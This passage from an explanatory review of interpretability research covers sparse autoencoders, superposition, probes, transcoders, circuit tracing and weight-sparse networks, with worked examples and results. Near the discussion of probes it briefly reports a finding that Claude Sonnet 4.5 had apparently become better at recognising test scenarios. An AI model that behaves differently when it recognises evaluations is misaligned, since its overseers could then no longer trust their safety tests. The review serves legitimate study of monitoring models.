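where $y_i$ is the count of feature $i$, $\eta_i$ is its average count, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is a weight. A prior called the horseshoe pushes most of the weights close to zero and hardly shrinks the large ones. Each feature also has a background rate, which accounts for counts that have nothing to do with the factors.

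In a test on 50,000 records with 30 unrelated count features, the new encoder correctly left out every feature, while the older method's decoder seemed to show groups. When the researchers gave every third feature a shared structure, the encoder picked out those ten.

They then analysed 1,949,788 hospital visits by Medicare patients, sorting the diagnoses into 136 categories and summarising them with four latent variables. The decoder's table suggests that lower respiratory disorders are the main determinant of the second latent variable, but the encoder's weights show that heart disease is. Lung cancer barely appears in the decoder because it is rare, yet it has a large weight in the encoder. Dividing by $\eta_i$ also favours rare diagnoses. If two diagnoses have the same $\alpha$, one that averages 0.02 codes per visit adds 25 times as much per code as one that averages 0.5.

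The encoder is the equation itself, so it needs no separate explanation. Because each latent variable is a short sum, a threshold on it translates into a rule about diagnoses. For instance, a patient with a lung cancer code would generally fall in the medium or high group for the second latent variable, depending on their other respiratory codes.

A sum with fewer terms can also be harder to manipulate. If the pixel example used 41 weights of 0.1 instead of 4,096 weights of 0.01, the sum would respond equally to random noise. But changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could shift it by at most 0.41, compared with 4.1 for the original sum.

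Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up flexibility. They allow a curved function for each feature but add the contributions, so the effect of one feature can't depend on another. Such a model can't find the horizontal position of a white square whose size varies. A square with sides of 20 pixels consists of four squares with sides of 10. If a weighted sum gives the correct position for every small square, then for a large square centred 2 pixels to the right of the origin it gives the total of the four small positions, $-3-3+7+7=8$, instead of 2. Adding a constant can't correct this for every position. The encoder has to divide by the square's area, which a sum can't do.

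Cremer and colleagues measured a similar penalty on handwritten digits. They trained a VAE with a two-layer encoder, then kept the decoder fixed and trained a purely linear encoder to replace the original. The linear encoder's amortisation gap was 43.22 nats. The gap would probably have been smaller if the VAE had used a linear encoder from the start, because the decoder could have adapted to it. More flexible distributions for the latent variables reduced the gap to about 13 nats, but they used extra networks, which a person would also have to understand.

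A restricted encoder isn't always worse on new data. Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they compared on pictures of clothing, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason. For tables of diagnoses, a sparse sum may work almost as well as an unrestricted encoder. For images, the encoder needs operations such as division. Several layers of sparse weights could approximate these, but a person would have more steps to follow.

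## Do sparse features show what a language model is computing?

Chang and colleagues made an encoder readable by restricting its form before training. Large language models have already been trained, with billions of dense weights, and no short sum could replace one. Researchers therefore leave the model unchanged and try to translate its activations into quantities that a person can name.

### More features than dimensions

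A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It holds a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to its numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a public model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers.

A narrow bottleneck is a poor way to summarise a language model's features. Each sentence concerns only a few things, but the model has to handle anything a sentence might concern, and most of those things are rare. Suppose the model marks legal citations by shifting its activations 5 units in one direction, and one token in a thousand belongs to a citation. The variance in that direction is about 0.001 × 25 = 0.025. A linear VAE with a noise variance of 0.1 would drop the direction, however much it matters in legal texts.

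Reading the 768 numbers one at a time doesn't work well either, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. According to this hypothesis, the model represents more features (properties of the text) than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a very small network:

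$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\max(0,\;W^\top h+b).$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, $h$ has only $m<n$ numbers, and $y$ is the network's attempt to recover $x$.

A network with $W=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$ stores two features in one number, $h=x_1-x_2$, and outputs $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$. If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. If both are active at strength 1, then $h=0$ and both are lost. When each feature is independently active 5% of the time, this happens in 2.6% of the inputs that have any active feature. When each is active half the time, it happens in 33%. Sharing a dimension therefore causes few errors if the features are rare.

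*Toy Models of Superposition* measures how much of a dimension each feature gets. If $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the share is

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Each feature in the example gets half a dimension. Three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane get two thirds of a dimension each. In both cases the shares add up to the number of dimensions, as they generally did in the toy networks when the features were packed efficiently.

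A larger space has room for many more feature directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so thousands can coexist with little interference as long as few are active together. But some features may still not get a direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate phase of the toy model in which the directions already overlap and the network still leaves some features out.

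### A wide layer with few active latents

If superposition is right, the remedy is to reverse the VAE's design. A sparse autoencoder has many more latent variables (usually called latents) than the activation has numbers, but only a few may be active for any one token. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

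$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1 .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions, as in Olshausen and Field's model of image patches. The columns are fixed at length 1, which prevents the kind of rescaling that could have undermined the oi-VAE's penalty.

The TopK variant instead keeps only the $k$ largest activations, which avoids the shrinkage seen in the lasso. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses $k=64$. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

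Take the three directions at 120 degrees, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and let the encoder use the same directions as weights, with no biases:

| True feature strengths | Activation $x$ | Encoder sums | Latents $f$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

The autoencoder recovers a feature perfectly when it is active alone, but when two are active it misses the weaker one. The second activation has an exact sparse description, (2, 1, 0), but no encoder of this form finds the right description for every pair of features. This is a small example of the amortisation gap. An L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.4$ would also lower the best value in the first row from 2 to 1.8.

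### What the first autoencoders found

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model, and Cunningham and colleagues did the same with other small models. They found latents for recognisable things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. One latent in Bricken's study responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider autoencoder, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

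The method then spread to large models. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a larger autoencoder had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. With 128 active latents per token, TopK disturbed GPT-4's predictions less than other designs with the same reconstruction error, although the researchers were less confident in these runs than in those on GPT-2. An extra term in the loss almost eliminated dead latents, which never activate and so waste capacity.

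Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers use other language models to do it. One model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. Another model uses the explanation to predict which new passages activate the latent, and the accuracy of its predictions is the interpretability score. High scores were a large part of the early case for the method, but they did not show whether the latents belonged to the language model or only to the autoencoder used to describe it.

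### Changing the random seed

One way to find out is to train the autoencoder twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small public model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

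Only 42% of the latents were shared. In a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. When nine autoencoders were compared, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still had no match in any other. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One that was missing from the other autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1.

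An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. The difference probably comes from the design of the autoencoders, because Paulo and Belrose found that those with an L1 penalty learn much more similar features across seeds than TopK ones do, and that the similarity falls as the number of latents grows.

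The best defence of sparse features so far comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Deleting stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, even though four unstable latents were together active more often than one stable latent. On average, each unstable latent was active 0.18% of the time, against 0.44% for each stable one. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, against 11.3% of those for stable latents.

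Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation for the instability is Thurstone's rotation problem again. The unstable latents of different runs spanned much the same subspace, though their individual directions differed. To show how this can happen, the researchers made artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When 20 directions are crowded into a plane, many other sets of directions describe the data about as well. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

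More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An L1 penalty cut it to 0.3%, but the autoencoder then explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK with a similar number of active latents.

Sparse autoencoders need far less data to reconstruct their inputs well than to learn stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction only modestly worse than the reference, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Interpretability scores didn't rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they fell. Ghosh and colleagues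 prove that the features must eventually agree if the best solution is unique and training finds it, but they have to assume both conditions. Uniqueness is the identifiability condition that sparsity alone didn't guarantee for VAEs.

### Changing the number of latents

A latent that reappears under every seed might still depend on how many latents the designer allowed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different widths on GPT-2 to see whether any width gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further.

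To test completeness, they added latents from a wider autoencoder to a narrower one, reasoning that if the reconstruction improved, the narrower one had been missing something. In an autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder with 768 latents, and adding latents of this kind generally improved the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the narrower autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

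The wider autoencoder also had latents that combined several from the narrow one, and the sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions. A blue square then needs two active latents of strength 1, with an L1 norm of 2. A single "blue square" latent, halfway between the two directions, needs a strength of only 1.41. An autoencoder with room for all nine combinations can therefore lower its penalty by learning them instead of the six simple features. (TopK has the same incentive, because each combination uses one place instead of two.)

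Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a small sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a large one. The small autoencoder described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of its 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, but also electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only explanations of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The breakdown is partial, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, but it is evidence against treating the latents of a wide autoencoder as a model's basic concepts. Finding the same latent across seeds doesn't prove that it is basic either, since every seed might learn the same "blue square".

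### Random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance, so these networks had learned nothing. They then trained TopK autoencoders on these networks in the usual way, sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and had a language model explain and score them.

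In many settings, especially with larger models, the random networks' interpretability scores were close to those of the trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had found that the scores differed between trained and random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in small models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word was fed into the network as new random noise.

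The results make sense because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A latent can therefore respond to that word, and "the word *often*" is an easy explanation to check. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In trained networks this number grew in later layers, where we would expect more abstract features, but in random networks it stayed low. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find something in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing there.

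The stability of latents across runs distinguishes trained models from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents reappeared from run to run, although many still had high interpretability scores.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained the rest, and another did the same with the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. It also did about as well at editing single facts, such as making the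 model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

The soft-frozen result is weaker than it looks. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder could learn a great deal. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did clearly worse in some respects, explaining about 60% of the variance compared with 85% for full training, and scoring about 0.6 on editing instead of 0.72. But in a standard test that predicts a concept from the single best latent, the frozen and trained decoders both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents, one will often match a concept by luck.

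Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they already knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the same number of latents as there were features.

| Features | Design | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| All equally common | BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
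| A few common, most rare | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |
| A few common, most rare | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |

(Matryoshka autoencoders learn broad features and finer ones together.) The second half of the table is more like language, and there the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoders to find them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to catch a rare but dangerous behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

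### Comparison with simple probes

The latents could be useful even if they aren't the model's own units. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the original activations.

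They then imitated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding the latent-based probes to the available methods changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks and made the average result slightly worse. They expected sparse features to help more when examples were few, when one answer was rare, when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts. The latents had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

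A readable label can make a latent seem more general than it is. One latent that seemed to mean "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a small advantage for latent-based probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage when they combined each latent's activity over the whole text, which raised the share of tasks on which latent-based probes did better from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too. The latents helped them notice that many sentences in a well-known grammar data set were mislabeled, though logistic regression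 led to the same discovery. They point out that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, so the results are better evidence of how useful the latents are than of whether they match those features.

Laboratories have drawn different conclusions. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simple probes proved better at detecting harmful requests. Anthropic kept using them, and in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September it looked for features that had grown stronger during training. Many of these features concerned artificial or suspicious scenarios, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers must decide in advance what a probe should detect, whereas a list of features can show them something they had not thought to look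 for. The comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues would not reveal this kind of benefit.

### From features to steps

Suppose an autoencoder has a stable, well-tested latent for Texas that becomes active as a model reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The encoder shows which weighted sum of the residual stream's numbers activates the latent, but not how earlier layers produced those numbers. The latent would look the same if the text had mentioned Texas directly.

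To explain the step from Dallas to Texas, we have to look inside the language model's layers. In each layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and then a small dense network called the MLP processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for the MLP. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and is trained to predict the MLP's output. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders for tracing circuits.

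With transcoders in place, the influence of one latent on another is simple arithmetic. If latent $i$ in an early layer has activation $a_i$, it adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. If latent $j$ in a later layer reads the stream with encoder weights $e_j$, the direct contribution is

$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

In a made-up example, a "Dallas" latent with activation $a_i=3$ and $d_i\cdot e_j=0.5$ adds 1.5 to the "Texas" latent. If a "state" latent adds 0.6 and the bias subtracts 0.2, the total is 1.9. Without "Dallas", it would be 0.4. The product $d_i\cdot e_j$ is the same for every text, and only $a_i$ changes.

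Anthropic built its attribution graphs on this arithmetic. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. They run the original model on a single prompt and record how strongly each token attends to the others. They then hold these attention patterns fixed, replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add corrections so that the activations match the original model's exactly. The contributions then add up, so they can draw a graph whose nodes are tokens, active latents and corrections, and remove the weakest links.

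The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, Dallas leads to Texas, which combines with features for naming a capital to produce Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features in the original model with that of California features, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a readable label because it shows that the model uses an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

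The researchers report substantial limits. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without corrections, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The corrections are unexplained, so a graph explains little when they account for much of the influence. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why attention linked those tokens. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the model may answer a different question about Dallas by another path.

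The doubts about latents may also apply to transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues say their frozen baselines would work for transcoders too, but they haven't run that test. If a transcoder learned a "blue square" latent, the graph would show one step where the model might take two. A transcoder also has to match only the MLP's output, so it could produce the right output by a different method, like the two bar encoders that agree on every clean bar. Changing a feature in the original model, as in the Dallas test, can confirm that the feature affects the answer, but it can't show how the MLP computed it.

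## Do sparse weights make the steps of a computation readable?

Researchers replace an MLP with a transcoder because the MLP is hard to read. In GPT-2 small, the first step of each MLP has 768 × 3,072 weights (about 2.4 million), and almost none of them is zero, so each input affects nearly every unit. Making the weights sparse removes most of these connections, so a person can try to read the network's own steps instead of a transcoder's.

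One unit can affect another only along an unbroken path of non-zero weights. If a layer of 1,000 units lies between them, a dense network connects them by 1,000 two-step paths. If only 1 weight in 100 is non-zero and the zeros fall at random, each path has a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 chance of remaining. An average of 0.1 paths remain per pair, so most pairs have no connection through that layer, whatever the input.

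Sparse activations don't guarantee that unrelated latents won't interact. Two transcoder latents interact through the product $d_i\cdot e_j$, which is almost never exactly zero because their directions overlap a little even when the latents are unrelated. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by the team that trained weight-sparse transformers, calls the absence of such "interference weights" the big advantage of their method.

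### Pruning a finished network

The easiest way to get sparse weights is to prune a trained network. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and repeatedly deleted the smallest 20% of its remaining weights. After each cut, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again.

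They scored the result by comparing the part of an image where a unit is most active with the part that people had labelled as, say, a dog or a bed. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area. Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 they checked. The number held steady until about a sixth of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy.

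This measure could not have detected simpler steps, though. A unit that responds to dogs gets the same score whether it has 40 incoming connections or 400. (The choice of measure also troubled a later study of another image classifier, *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024), which found that its interpretability score wasn't always meaningful, especially for networks with low accuracy.)

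Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested the steps more directly in vision transformers. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes (units and other internal activations) that still reproduces the model's decision about that object when every other node is held at its average activation. In the dense model, such a circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. After Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model, the circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

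The pruned circuits did contain about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights everywhere. Part of the increase in nodes may come from the test, since fixing nodes at an average disrupts pruned models more. When Zhang used activations from other images instead, one of the 90% pruned models no longer had clearly larger circuits, but no version of the test Zhang tried gave clearly smaller circuits.

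### Training under a weight limit

Gao and colleagues imposed the limit during training, so their networks could learn a different solution from the one a dense network finds. Their networks were also much sparser than Zhang's, with about 1 non-zero weight in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from imposing the limit during training and how much from the greater sparsity.

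The limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training. Each step keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. The training update also adjusts weights that are currently zero, so a deleted connection can return if its update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. Gao and colleagues generally also keep at least four weights per unit, because a unit with fewer is more likely to stop activating permanently.

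To test whether this makes the computation simpler, they wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between *.add* and *+=* after the variable's name.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every node an adjustable number that determined whether it stayed in the circuit, and they fixed each removed node at its average activation over the training data. The search minimised the task error plus a penalty on the number of remaining nodes, until the circuit just reached a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

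Size here means the number of edges, which are non-zero weights between nodes in the circuit. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicts Python about equally well. But counting edges somewhat favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them and a sparse one might have ten. Zhang found the same problem with counting weights.

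In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) partially replicated the result with small two-layer models trained on simple English stories, counting nodes rather than edges. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, by a smaller margin. So the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges, although it does depend on the task.

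Freezing everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but the search had already selected it for that. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each circuit is necessary by freezing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, even though the circuits contain a tiny fraction of the nodes.

### A circuit that closes a string

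The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely. It relies on an attention head, where the current token has a number called a query, and each token has two more, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and copies the weighted average of the values to the current token.

1. When the model reads the opening quotation mark, one unit in the first MLP becomes positive for either kind of mark. A second unit becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
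2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit as the key and the second as the value.
3. At the end of the string, the query is always positive, so the head gives most weight to the opening mark and copies its value.
4. A positive value raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

In a made-up example, the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)\approx0.94$. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs about 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one.

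This account simplifies the computation by treating the query as constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value throughout the training data, which raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the approximation is decent but not exact. The two units and the key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of these components keep the same meaning across all of the training data.

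### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far to measure how deeply the list is nested. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second head makes the model close two brackets.

Because the circuit averages over tokens, its measure of nesting shrinks as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but the same two in 200 tokens give 0.01, which is less than a single bracket gives in a short list. If the model works this way, it should fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole, unpruned model, and it closed such lists with one bracket instead of two. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

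The diagram predicted errors on a new kind of input, so it does more than fit the examples that produced it. It meets the standard set by the bar encoders and the stray pixel, since someone who understood the steps could predict what the network would do. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

Explaining a circuit this clearly takes work. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. That circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could trace it without starting from examples of the task.

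### When the search invents a circuit

A circuit extracted from a model with sparse weights may not be the one the model uses. Drori ran a circuit search on a nonsensical task, in which a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when" if the name is a woman's and "is" if it is a man's. There is no reason to expect the model to do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, which continues with "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes.

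A circuit can also solve a real task by the wrong method. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", which matches the first name. In all the examples used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the wrong rule and failed almost completely when both people were the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

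Freezing nodes can create abilities that the model lacks. One way is through the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If 100 nodes each push the stream slightly towards the right answer and a circuit keeps only five of them, the rescaling enlarges their small push to make up for the rest. When Drori held the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Zhang guarded against the same effect. Another way is to freeze nodes whose effects would normally cancel out. A commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to freeze, so that a circuit can't depend on a convenient selection.

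Drori set the discarded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, but with averages the pronoun task needs about 100 nodes. The reverse test doesn't settle whether the circuits are faithful, because it shows that a circuit's nodes matter to the full model but not that they do the same job there. In Drori's examples, some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. As Drori says, these results are evidence against the search, not against sparse training. The criticism doesn't apply to the bracket experiment, because it tested the whole model.

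### What it costs, and bridges to dense models

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as a dense model of the same ability. This is partly because scattered zeros break up the dense blocks of numbers that the hardware multiplies fastest. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, does about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

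With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as an open problem.

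Since nobody will rebuild the largest models with sparse weights, Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention and MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training penalises errors in this translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other at some layer.

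Gao and colleagues ran a test on a dense model and a sparse model, each with four layers. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge between the models to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

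This shows that the dense model has a direction that represents the type of quotation mark and affects the model's output, but the dense model may compute the type in a different way. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also found that sparse and dense models tend to struggle with the same tokens, which is only weak evidence that the models work the same way.

### One weight at a time

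A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, whereas Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sought rules for single weights that would hold across all of a model's training text. To find a rule, they deleted a weight, collected the tokens whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model for up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that picks out those tokens.

A rule has to pass two tests. With the weight deleted everywhere, they first restore it only where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs (the recovery). Then they restore it only where the rule doesn't apply (the inverse). The score is

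$$\min(\text{recovery},\;1-\text{inverse}).$$

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.0001 of that increase, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. The test excludes any rule that applies to more than half of all tokens, since such a rule could pass by being vague.

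The results depend heavily on how strictly one checks the rules against new text:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high. The fairest comparison is between the two models that share an architecture and training text. Between those two, the sparse model's advantage grows from less than twofold to more than sixfold as the test gets stricter. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

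One unit in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a separate rule for each weight, some for single digits and others for two- or three-digit numbers. We learn more from these weights than from the unit alone, because they show what it combines.

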